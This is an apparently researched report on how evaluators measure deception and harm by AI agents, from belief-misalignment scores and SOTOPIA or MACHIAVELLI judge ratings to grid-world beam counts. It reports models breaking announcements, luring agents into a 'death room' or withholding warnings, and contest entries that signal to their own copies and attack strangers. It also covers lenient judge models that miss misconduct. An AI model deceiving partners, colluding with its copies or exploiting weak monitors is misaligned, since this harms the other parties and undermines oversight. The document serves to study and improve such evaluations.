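Here φ (phi) is a list of ones and zeros marking each fact as true or false. The lists b_0 and b_n give the listener's beliefs before the speaker's first utterance and after the last, and n is the number of utterances. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. When beliefs are also ones and zeros, this sum is the number of facts the listener has wrong. R is positive when the conversation leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth and negative when it brings them closer.

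For example, there are four possible facts about Maeve's crate: the apples are sweet, they were picked this week, they are free of worms, and another buyer wants them. Only the first is true, so φ = (1, 0, 0, 0). Linnea starts by believing none of them, b_0 = (0, 0, 0, 0), so she is wrong about one.

Maeve first says that her customers love how sweet the apples are and that she sorted the crate herself this week. Both claims are true, but Linnea concludes that the apples are also fresh and free of worms. Her beliefs are now (1, 1, 1, 0), with two errors. Maeve then says that a merchant from the next town asked about the apples yesterday, which is also true. Linnea now believes she has a rival, so her beliefs are (1, 1, 1, 1), with three errors. So R = (3 − 1)/2 = 1, although Maeve made no false statements.

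The example also shows two weaknesses of the formula. Linnea's correct new belief about sweetness cancels out one of her three false ones, so a speaker can offset a serious deception with a few trivial truths. If Maeve adds eight remarks about the weather, n rises to 10 and R falls to 0.2, even though Linnea is just as badly misled. An evaluator should report the total number of false beliefs the listener acquired and, separately, the number that could affect her decision.

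#### Tasks, models and human judgments

Abdulhai and colleagues used four tasks:

- **House showing.** A seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house with five yes-or-no features, such as a garage and a quiet neighbourhood.
- **Nutrition.** A nutritionist advises a reluctant patient on how to have more energy.
- **Charity.** A fundraiser asks a donor for up to $2, knowing some unflattering facts about the charity.
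- **Deal or No Deal.** Two agents divide books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other.

The researchers generated more than 24,000 conversations with eight models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. One of the models was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which is larger than the contest's model and from the same family.

Twenty annotators rated 60 of the conversations from 1 to 5 to test whether the measure matches people's idea of deception. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with belief misalignment. The next highest correlation was 0.738, with the total change in the listener's beliefs in either direction. With only 60 conversations, the gap between these two may well be chance. The correlation was 0.672 for the share of utterances that a judge model labelled deceptive, 0.609 for the share it labelled false, and 0.584 for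 its ratings of deceptiveness.

The total-change measure has an obvious flaw, though. In one of the published conversations, an honest seller corrects a buyer who began with two false beliefs about the house. The buyer's errors fall from two to zero over three utterances, so R is −0.67. But the seller's total-change score is high, at 2, because the buyer changed her mind so often before reaching the truth.

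#### The rates

The headline result is that the models deceived in about 26% of dialogue turns without being instructed to. This matches the average share of utterances that the judge model flagged as deceptive, which ranged from 12% in the nutrition task to 40% in Deal or No Deal. The figure therefore measures how often statements looked deceptive to the judge, and it doesn't show how often a listener ended up with a false belief.

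Belief misalignment, which is a score rather than a rate, averaged 0.41 across the tasks and models after rescaling to a range from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, house-showing scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer's error unchanged would score about 0.67. The average house-showing score of 0.42 would then correspond to about −0.37 before rescaling, meaning that the typical buyer ended up better informed. Only one of the eight models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reached 0.67 on this task. These results are still compatible with a lot of lying, because a seller can answer four questions honestly, lie about the fifth and have a negative score before rescaling.

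The two measures also rank the tasks differently. Listeners' belief misalignment was highest in the charity task and lowest in Deal or No Deal, but Deal or No Deal had the largest share of utterances flagged as deceptive, and charity ranked third. The conclusion about where deception is common could therefore reverse depending on which figure an evaluator publishes.

#### Does the score track deception?

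Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the tasks with explicit instructions to lie or to be honest. If belief misalignment measures deception, the instruction to lie should raise it. In the house-showing task, only two of the eight models scored higher when told to lie than when told to be honest. One scored the same and five scored lower. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when asked for honesty, but the score may also reflect something other than deception.

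One of their own examples points to the second explanation. In a charity conversation, the fundraiser talks at length about a planned community kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues give this conversation a raw score of 0.25 and attribute it to the omission. But according to their record of the donor's beliefs, the donor already thought at the start that the charity had helped 100 children. The donor held this false belief both before and after the conversation, so it added nothing to the score.

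The score came from two false beliefs the donor supposedly formed: that the charity was new and spent heavily on administration, and that it was not planning the kitchen. Neither belief would help a fundraiser, and the second contradicts almost everything the fundraiser said. The model estimating the donor's beliefs most likely got them wrong.

The omission was still arguably deceptive, since the fundraiser left the donor with a convenient false belief. An evaluator can capture this by comparing the listener's final beliefs with those she would have held after talking to a reference speaker who answers openly, just as loss is measured against a baseline. The comparison would also reduce the effect of mistakes in estimating beliefs, as long as those mistakes were equally common with both speakers.

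Concordia's checkpoints can reduce the guesswork about what a listener believes. The evaluator can question the listener in a copy of the simulation and then discard the copy. The original listener never sees the questions, so they can't make it suspicious. The answers would still be generated text, but they would at least come from the program that makes the listener's decisions.

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception's effect on the listener's beliefs but not how much it harmed the listener. In an illustrative negotiation over a river, they calculate a payoff of 0.74 for the deceiving country and 0.38 for the other. Nobody can tell how much of that gap the deception caused without a second run in which the deceiving country negotiates honestly.

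### Plans, announcements and actions

Later studies have turned the promise check into an experiment. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a group of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will announce. The agents then make their announcements in turn, and finally choose their actions. When an agent doesn't do what it announced, Shi and colleagues count the broken announcement as premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement, and as impulsive if the two matched.

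GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick were tested on six standard games. In groups made up of a single model, the share of announcements that players broke varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% in Weakest Link, where the whole group's reward depends on its least hard-working member. Claude ranged from 0% in Weakest Link to 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%. A single deception rate for a model would therefore depend mostly on which games the evaluator picked.

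In the games where agents broke their word most, more than 90% of the broken announcements were premeditated, so forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5% premeditated. Shi and colleagues point out that the private plan is generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The Diner's Dilemma shows why even a premeditated broken announcement need not hurt anyone. Five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, and an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner nets 3. If one diner announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, the bill comes to 16 and each person pays 3.2. The cheat then nets 6.8, and each of the others nets 1.8, which is 1.2 less than if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

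Groups of GPT-5.2 agents typically announced cheap dishes but ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00 each. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing expensive dishes and ordering cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each, almost the maximum of 3. Counting broken announcements makes the two groups look equally dishonest, even though those of the Llama agents left everyone better off.

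The GPT-5.2 agents may not have deceived one another either. After each round, the agents rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.2's ratings in this game stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. If nobody believes the announcements, a false one changes no beliefs and causes no loss. The Claude agents went against every announcement they made in the first round but only 6% in the second, and their trust ratings rose from 1.00 to 2.92 over the game.

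Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in one group, which is closer to meeting strangers. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. These gaps show which models earned more, but not what the others would have earned with partners who kept their word.

*When Agents Lie* let the agents write their own announcements, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the one-shot version of the experiment, assigned them. It told each of nine models what that model and the other players had announced, then asked it to choose an action that would maximise its payoff. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. On average, they took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by departing without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the opportunities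 to gain at the group's expense.

Calling these departures lies is a stretch, because the model never made the promise. An agent that always orders the expensive dish "breaks its word" whenever the researchers have it announce the cheap one. The other players existed only as lines in the prompt, so there was also no one to deceive. The researchers had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most models it found little or no awareness of breaking a promise in the majority of cases. They conclude that the models mostly pursued their payoffs without reflecting on the announcement. They measure harm by the group's total welfare, not by any one player's loss.

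*Four Bridges* (2026) comes closer to recording what happens to the victims. In its game, only one agent knows which room is the "death room". Claude Opus 5 proposed that room to another agent in 90% of its runs as the informed player, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. Grok 4.6 more often withheld what it knew, in 69% of its runs, either by staying silent or by endorsing a plan that put somebody in the death room. A check for false statements would miss the silent cases.

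At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94% of all runs. The rate was about the same whether the informed agent lured the others, kept quiet or behaved honestly, except when it fully disclosed what it knew. Luring may still have changed who entered. Both luring and silence left the others worse off than full disclosure did.

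## Language models as judges of hostile or unfair conduct

An agent can insult or threaten a co-player without lying or reducing her payoff. Payoffs and belief measures miss such conduct, so somebody has to read the transcript. A contest produces more transcripts than its organisers can read, so they may use a judge model, a language model that reads a transcript and rates the conduct in it. Smith and colleagues used one in the Concordia contest, and its output is the closest thing they published to a direct record of how the agents behaved.

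### Three readings of a contest transcript

Smith and colleagues describe only three of the four modules of qualitative analysis they announce. In the first, a language model read an agent's code, summarised the strategy the team seemed to intend, and judged whether the logged actions were consistent with it. It found mismatches, which fits the entrants' complaint that their agents said one thing and did another. But this check measures how faithfully an agent follows its design, whatever that design is. The team behind peace_agent meant it to manipulate opponents, so it would have passed by manipulating them successfully and failed by being honest.

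In the second module, the model described each agent's negotiating style in three to five sentences, covering attributes such as cooperativeness and the pace of its concessions. Its description of Maeve, the apple merchant, lists adaptability, patience and "cooperative intent" among her qualities. It mentions that she gave a rationale for her price, but not whether the rationale was true. Her claim to have paid two coins apiece is quoted below the description, which could have been the same if she had paid only one.

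The other published descriptions are just as flattering. Ivy Mossheart, who fails to agree on a price for some fruit, is described as showing "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". Ella, who seeks an alliance in State Formation, is described as "composed and diplomatic" when others dismiss her. Three examples can't show that the model was too kind, but a description of an agent behaving badly would have been more informative.

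In the third module, the model scored each agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency, and gave a brief reason for each score based on the dialogue. These ratings did not affect the ranking. Smith and colleagues cite low scores for fairness, empathy and consistency to support their finding that agents were often selfish or distracted. They don't name the judge model, and no humans scored the same transcripts.

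### Did the fairer agents earn more?

Smith and colleagues write that the ratings "correlated with higher returns", but they give no correlation coefficient and don't say which traits they mean. A positive correlation with fairness would support the organisers' premise that agents do well by cooperating, but one with aggressiveness would be bad news.

They also don't say whether they compared whole entries or single episodes. With 26 entries, counting the baseline, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.39 or stronger, positive or negative, one time in twenty. With ten unrelated traits, there is a 40% chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

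Even a strong correlation between warmth and scores might reflect differences between scenarios more than agents' conduct. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and friends choosing a pub probably talk more warmly than workers whose boss has cut their pay. If the pub scenarios also had higher scores, the two would be correlated even if warmth never raised an agent's score. Comparing agents only within the same scenario would rule this out.

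The judge model may also rate conduct by its outcome. For example, it might rate a firm seller as skilled if the sale closes but as stubborn if it fails. Ivy's description shows that a failed deal did not always lead to an unfavorable judgment. An evaluator could test this by giving the judge model the same conversation with two different endings. If the fairness score changes, part of its correlation with returns comes from the rating method.

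Blind rating would prevent this by removing the ending, the payoffs and the entry's name from the transcript. Names can suggest a verdict. For example, Maeve's entry was called shuqing_bossy in the heading of her published description, and another was called FairAltruisticV2.

Having the judge model rate each transcript repeatedly would show how much of a score is chance. Averaging ten independent ratings would reduce the typical size of that noise by about two thirds but, as with the game master's rulings, would not remove a consistent bias. To estimate that bias, the evaluator needs a different kind of judge, preferably several people who rate a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the model's scores.

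### SOTOPIA's seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), published a year before the contest, presented a fuller rating scheme and compared its judge model with human raters. Two agents play characters with private goals. One might want to buy an antique chair for $80 while the other wants to sell it for $90. They take turns to speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave, for up to 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues built 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and used GPT-4 both to play characters and to judge the results.

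Each agent receives seven scores at the end of an episode. The last column of the table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores when language models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Correlation with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the agent gained or lost | 0.62 |
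| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship and the agent's reputation improved | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent acted naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms and laws | 0.33 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information the agent gained | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent gave away its own secrets | 0.22 |

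The social-rules and relationship scores come closest to measuring how an agent treats its partner, whereas leaking a secret mostly hurts the agent itself. The social-rules scale has no positive values because Zhou and colleagues regard obeying the rules as the baseline. The relationship score mixes the partner's interests with the agent's own reputation.

The financial and goal scores measure an agent's own success, but the partner receives them too, so the partner's financial score shows how the encounter turned out for it. Zhou and colleagues ran every pairing of four models on the same tasks, so researchers could keep the partner fixed, change the model it faces and calculate something close to H_j.

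The pairings did show that weak models make their partners do worse. In one scenario, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common, and failed because Llama 2 kept ignoring the question. GPT-4's character did worse than it would have with a competent partner, although nobody had treated it badly.

The overall score can hide mistreatment because, as *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) explains, it is a plain average of all seven dimensions. Suppose an honest car seller scores 5 for his goal, 1 for money, 1 for the relationship and 0 for social rules, while a dishonest one scores 10, 4, −2 and −4. These scores add up to 7 for the honest seller and 8 for the dishonest one, so if their other scores are equal, the dishonest seller has the higher average.

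Averages from different papers may use different scales. The ranges in the table imply an average between −30/7 and 40/7, whereas *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which uses SOTOPIA, gives a range of −25/7 to 45/7.

#### Where GPT-4 and people disagreed

To check the judge model, Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 200 episodes on the same seven dimensions without knowing whether a human or a model was playing. The workers agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.503, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

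GPT-4's scores agreed with human scores most closely on whether an agent achieved its goal, and much less on whether it behaved properly. For social rules the correlation was 0.33, so the human scores explain only about 11% of the variation in GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 also often gave higher scores than people did on social rules and secrets, which means it was more lenient.

The low correlation may partly reflect how rare misconduct was. By GPT-4's ratings, the four models averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 on social rules, on a scale that goes down to −10. Most episodes presumably contained no breach, and two judges' ratings are unlikely to correlate strongly when there is so little variation. To test whether a judge model recognises bad conduct, an evaluator would need a sample with many examples of it, including transcripts written for the purpose.

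In a smaller experiment on the 20 hardest tasks, people played against GPT-4. The people achieved more of their goals, averaging 5.95 to GPT-4's 4.85, but scored −0.60 on social rules while GPT-4 scored 0. GPT-4 judged these conversations as well as playing in them, but human raters' scores showed similar trends, which makes favouritism less likely. With only 40 conversations, a few rude players could account for the gap in social rules.

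A lenient judge model does more damage when its scores are also used to train agents. *SOTOPIA-π* used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal and collected human ratings as a check. If the judge model misses certain breaches, training on its scores does not penalize an agent for them.

### Harm labels in text adventures

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, labels each action in advance, so new transcripts do not need to be judged individually. It consists of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks actions from a menu. Thirteen labels mark ethical violations, including deception, manipulation, theft, broken promises, unfair treatment and non-physical harm such as emotional bullying. Another label, disutility, marks actions that lower other characters' well-being.

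Pan and colleagues automated the labelling with language models and reported that the models did it better than human annotators. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) re-ran ten of the games using labels that combine several experts' annotations, which they call gold-standard. When they trained classifiers to predict these labels, they left out cases on which crowdworkers had not reached a consensus. This makes the training data cleaner but removes the cases in which harm is hardest to judge.

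The harm score compares an agent with a player who chooses at random:

score = 100 × (agent's average count) / (random player's average count)

The random player's average comes from 1,000 playthroughs. A deception score of 150 means the agent deceived other characters 1.5 times as often as the random player did. The table gives some of Mujtaba and colleagues' results, with game points as a percentage of the points available.

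| Player | Game points | All violations | Deception | Non-physical harm | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 185 | 177 |
| Trained with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 124 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 107 | 101 | 98 |
| Llama 2, told to behave morally | 12.4 | 97 | 108 | 89 | 101 |

The agent trained only for points did far more harm than the random player. A similar agent that was also penalized for predicted harm kept most of the points and avoided most of the excess violations, which means that much of the first agent's harm added very little to its score.

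The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model are harder to interpret. It earned barely more points than the random player and did about as much harm, so it may simply have been playing badly. Telling it to behave morally reduced non-physical harm but not deception, even though the instruction told it not to lie.

A random player is also an odd standard of decency, because it will sometimes kill somebody when a scene allows it. An agent that scores 100 has therefore still committed violations. Agents can't always reach zero either, because some scenes offer only violations. Mujtaba and colleagues included a player that used the labels to avoid violations, and it still scored 34 for deception.

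Counts also grow with the length and success of a playthrough. The agent trained only for points had 1.6 times the random player's violations but 2.5 times its points, so it committed about a third fewer violations per point. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), which used an earlier set of text adventures, divides harm by the share of the game completed. *TextQuests* (2025) recommends dividing by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. Both rates make comparisons fairer, but an evaluator should still publish the totals, because finishing the game does not reduce the harm done to victims along the way.

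Scores vary widely between games. The average disutility score of 177 has a standard deviation of 152 across the ten games, so a few games may account for much of it. Disutility also counts the scenes in which somebody's well-being falls, regardless of how far it falls, so a snub adds as much to the score as a massacre.

#### Characters who follow a script

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that in MACHIAVELLI the current scene and the chosen action completely determine the next scene, and that the labels never change. This makes the test repeatable, with the same theft labeled the same way every time, and rules out the mistakes that a Concordia game master can make.

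But the characters in MACHIAVELLI's stories can respond to the agent only in ways the author wrote. A character can't become suspicious because a promise sounded insincere, for example, so an evaluator can't replace a trusting victim with a wary one to test for exploitation. The agent also has to choose its actions from a menu, which means MACHIAVELLI shows only which of the author's harmful options it picks. Concordia can show how an agent treats people when nobody has suggested harming them.

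### How reliable are the judges?

When misconduct is rare, even an automatic judge with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than it finds real cases. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers, which are much smaller than a typical judge model, had an average accuracy of 88.8% and found 89.6% of the labelled cases. But most actions in the games are harmless, and precision (the share of flagged actions that really had the label), calculated from the published results, was about 45% for physical harm, 29% for deception and 11% for killing.

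The classifier performed by far the worst on fairness. It found two thirds of the unfair actions, but only about one in 75 of the actions it flagged as unfair actually were. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples. Fairness may also be inherently harder to recognise from a short passage, because the reader has to know what each side was entitled to, whereas a killing is usually plain from the words.

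People find harm difficult to judge too. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), annotators judged whether harmful behaviour by agents operating a computer for a user was deliberate or an accident in pursuit of a harmless goal. The annotators' kappa was 0.453. If the two answers were equally common, a pair of annotators would agree about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both the annotators and the automatic judge had trouble deciding whether behaviour was harmful. These agents weren't bargaining with anyone, so the figure is only indirect evidence about social transcripts.

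Abdulhai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found a correlation of 0.584 between a judge model's deceptiveness ratings and people's. This is higher than GPT-4's correlation of 0.33 with human ratings for social rules in SOTOPIA, but the two studies used different models, tasks and questions, so the gap doesn't show that judge models have improved.

When a judge model and human annotators disagree, the annotators may be wrong. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), models found more moral content in written posts than human annotators did. An independent expert reviewed selected posts where the gap was large and agreed with the models on most of them. One expert's review of selected cases doesn't show that models are better judges in general, but it is a reason to have a third person settle disagreements instead of assuming the annotators are right.

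Two judges can also agree for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore asked people and models for both a verdict on each scenario and the moral principle behind it, and compared their verdicts separately from their principles. A contest evaluator could likewise ask for a reason with each fairness rating. A score of 2 could mean that the seller overcharged or only that he was curt, and averaging the scores hides the difference.

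A five-point scale adds another source of disagreement. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* kept only the labels for good and bad after a human study suggested that finer grades of severity were noisier. A judge model could similarly answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the seller threatened the buyer. It could also quote the sentence that supports each answer, so that a person can check the quotation in seconds.

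For each task, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives its judge model a written description of the actions that count as harmful. It compares the model's verdicts with experts' labels on all 250 tasks for two agents. For Haggling, such a description might list threats, insults, false claims about the goods and pressure on a buyer who has already refused. With written criteria, the judge model relies less on its general impression, but the criteria can miss mistreatment that nobody thought to list.

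### Polite swindlers and rude bargains

In the invented apple sale, a reference seller charges 5 for apples worth 6 to the buyer. Four other sellers could treat her as follows, where a negative loss is a benefit.

| Seller's conduct | Price | Buyer's loss against the reference seller | Evidence in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and honest | 4 | −1 | None |
| Calls her an idiot | 4 | −1 | An insult |
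| Friendly, but lies about the resale value | 7 | 2 | A false claim, if the judge model has the true value |
| Threatens to ruin her business | 7 | 2 | A threat |

A judge model would rate the insulting seller about as aggressive as the threatening one, although the insulting seller gave the buyer a good price. It would probably give the friendly liar the least aggressive rating possible and a good rating for empathy, despite the lie costing the buyer as much as the threat did. Tone, threats and contempt appear in the text, so a judge model can find them and a person can confirm them. The size of the buyer's loss has to be calculated from the payoffs and the baseline.

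A rating also can't establish cause. The buyer may have paid 7 because of the threat, or because she had misjudged the resale value before the seller spoke. The evaluator can test this by rerunning the simulation many times from a checkpoint just before the threat, both with the threat and with a neutral sentence in its place. If she pays 7 in 80% of the runs with the threat and 30% of those without it, the threat raises the rate by 50 percentage points. If she pays 7 equally often either way, the seller still threatened her, but her loss has some other cause.

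## How grid-world games measure harm, and how the two compare

Evaluators need judge models for Concordia because its agents affect each other through talk. Agents in the older grid-world games don't talk. They move square by square across a map, pick apples or berries for points, and in many of the games can fire a beam that temporarily disables another agent. The program records every shot and every apple, so an evaluator can count hostile acts without interpreting a conversation. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they start with random actions and gradually learn to repeat the ones that earn points.

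### Counting shots

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a two-player game called Gathering. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples regrow after a set delay. Players can also fire a beam at each other, and a player hit twice is removed from the map for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have all the apples while the other player is gone.

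The researchers measured aggression by the beam-use rate:

B = (shots the agent fires) / (steps on which both players are on the map)

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, varying the apple supply and removal time. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removed players stayed away longer. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which the researchers attributed to the fact that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

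The rate counts shots, whether or not they hit anyone. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and, for simplicity, a single hit removes a player for 25 steps. If an agent fires three times and hits each time, its rival is away for 75 steps. The two share the map for only 25 steps, so the rate is 3/25, or 0.12. An agent that fires 12 times and always misses shares the map with its rival for all 100 steps, so its rate is also 0.12.

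### Counting players still on the map

A second measure starts from the agents that take the hits. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a game in which apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby. If agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. One hit from the beam puts an agent in time-out for 25 steps. The researchers defined "peace" as

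P = E[ N·T − Σ_i Σ_t I(i, t) ] / T

where N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps, and I(i, t) is 1 if agent i is in time-out at step t and 0 otherwise. P is therefore the average number of agents still in play, and its highest possible value is N.

For example, suppose four agents play for 100 steps. One takes two hits, another takes one, and all three time-outs run their full length. The group loses 75 of its 400 agent-steps, so P = (400 − 75)/100 = 3.25. P would be the same if one agent had taken all three hits, and it doesn't depend on who fired them. A hit at the very end lowers P by less, because the episode finishes before the time-out does.

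Peace and welfare diverged widely during training. The agents began by moving at random. They soon learned not to fire, because firing gained them nothing, and peace rose. They also became so good at picking apples that, after about 900 training episodes, they were picking fast enough to destroy the supply. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

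Agents began fighting only later, once they learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. Peace then fell steadily, while the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Perolat and colleagues explain that agents in time-out could not strip the trees, which gave the apples time to grow back. Because peace was higher during the famine than during the recovery, an evaluator who looked only at peace would have rated the famine as the better outcome.

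The same researchers also varied how many members of a group had learned to use the beam. Late in training, in groups with more than five non-shooters, replacing one with a shooter raised the average return of the remaining non-shooters. Compared with a peaceful reference agent, the shooter therefore benefited, on average, the agents it was shooting at. Shooters earned more than non-shooters in every mix.

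### Background return

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, proposed a measure that covers harm from any cause. Melting Pot is the suite from which Concordia's contest took its substrates, scenarios and modes. Its main score is the focal return, but the paper suggests background return as a secondary measure of side effects on others. If R_i is player i's return, c_i is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent, and m of the N players are focal, then

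focal return = (1/m) · Σ_i c_i R_i

background return = (1/(N − m)) · Σ_i (1 − c_i) R_i

To calculate harm from background return, an evaluator reruns the scenario with a reference agent and takes the difference between the two background returns. This difference is H_j averaged over the background agents. The paper also suggests measuring inequality among their individual returns, which would show whether one agent bore most of the loss.

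The three measures can give different results for the same behavior. In this invented two-player game of 100 steps, one hit again removes a player for 25 steps, and the background agent would end with 20 apples if it played with a reference agent.

| Focal agent's conduct | Beam-use rate | Peace (maximum 2) | Background return | Harm against the reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks apples with restraint, never fires | 0 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
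| Fires 12 times and always misses | 0.12 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Fires three times and always hits | 0.12 | 1.25 | 5 | 15 |
| Never fires but strips the trees | 0 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

The agent that strips the trees scores perfectly on beam use and peace, yet it does almost as much damage as the agent that repeatedly knocks its neighbour out. Background return reflects both losses but not their causes, so the measures are more useful together than separately.

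### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

The Melting Pot contest tested these ideas on strangers. As Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report, it attracted more than 600 participants and used four substrates:

- **Clean Up.** Seven players eat apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river.
- **Allelopathic Harvest.** Sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster when most of them are one colour, but the players disagree about which colour is best.
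- **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena.** Eight players collect tokens that stand for cooperation or defection, then meet in pairs for a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Territory: Rooms.** Nine players start in separate rooms and mark walls as their own with a claiming beam. With a different beam, the zapping beam, they can break walls and eliminate each other.

Teams practised on 22 public scenarios. In the final evaluation, the organisers tested 23 teams' entries on 51 held-out scenarios, running most entries for 80 episodes per scenario. They ranked the teams by focal return, on a scale where 1 was the best result among earlier baseline agents and 0 was the worst. Eight teams scored above 1.

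The organisers then examined how the background agents had fared, which the Concordia report does not do. They plotted background returns for the top 12 teams and found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents doing poorly. The problem was worst with hard-coded entries, in which people had written the agents' rules by hand. Trivedi and colleagues don't give figures for the loss or compare the background returns with those a reference agent would have left, so their plots show which entries went with poor background returns but not how much harm any entry did.

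#### A password made of light

The winning team's entry was hard-coded, and its rules for Territory: Rooms are the clearest case of planned hostility to strangers in either contest. At the start of an episode, each of its agents turned and fired the claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a background player. Agents that met later had to identify themselves by firing the beam at first sight. An agent that fired it more than eight times was identified as a stranger, because a true copy had only eight other players to identify itself to.

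After sorting friends from strangers, the agents tried to get strangers within range of the zapping beam while staying out of the strangers' range. They also took advantage of the delay before a stranger could fire again. From step 70, they broke through walls to seize areas that were unclaimed or claimed by strangers.

Agents in the contest could communicate only through visible actions, and the team used one such action as a password so that copies of its agent could recognise each other. Some Concordia entrants also tried to recognise their copies, but their published descriptions include no plan to attack everyone else.

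Trivedi and colleagues publish images from one episode in which two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory. They don't say whose agents these were, and several teams had planned something similar. The team rookie wrote that players in this game should be "extremely aggressive". Its agents started by colouring only the middle walls in the four directions, and identified neighbours that did the same as allies. Another team, Tess-v1, trained its agents with a reward of 1 for killing another agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

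#### Strangers that nobody could recognise

In the Prisoner's Dilemma substrate, two teams wanted their agents to cooperate with their own copies and defect against everyone else. One of them, MeltingTeam, called this the ideal strategy but could not find a way for its agents to tell copies from strangers in the images they received. It trained them to cooperate with everybody instead, because it found that this generally earned more than defecting against everybody.

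MeltingTeam's experience gives some support to the organisers' belief that cooperation pays. It also suggests that agents treated strangers well partly because they couldn't recognise them. Where agents could recognise each other, as in Territory: Rooms, they could get a higher focal return by cooperating within their own group and attacking strangers.

Something similar but less overt happened in Clean Up. In one scenario, the background agents would clean the river if they saw a focal agent start cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the background agents cleaning, and then ate apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues do not regard this as necessarily antisocial. But the focal agents may well have left the background agents with fewer apples than a reference agent that did its share of the cleaning would have, and they could do this without firing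 at anyone.

The organisers write that they had not expected trained agents to exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not planned for hand-written agents. They conclude that several measures of social welfare would have prevented antisocial behaviour better than the single ranking did.

### What the top entries were good at

A later reanalysis by Tešić and colleagues asked whether the leading entries had won by cooperating. The organisers had labelled each held-out scenario with the demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a local convention. The reanalysis kept seven labels that went with lower scores and modelled an entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors:

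expected score = λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_7

If demand j is present in the scenario, λ_j equals θ_j, the entry's ability to meet that demand. For every absent demand, λ_j equals the same value ρ, which the researchers call the base chance. An entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, when none of the seven demands is present. When reciprocity is the only demand, its expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44.

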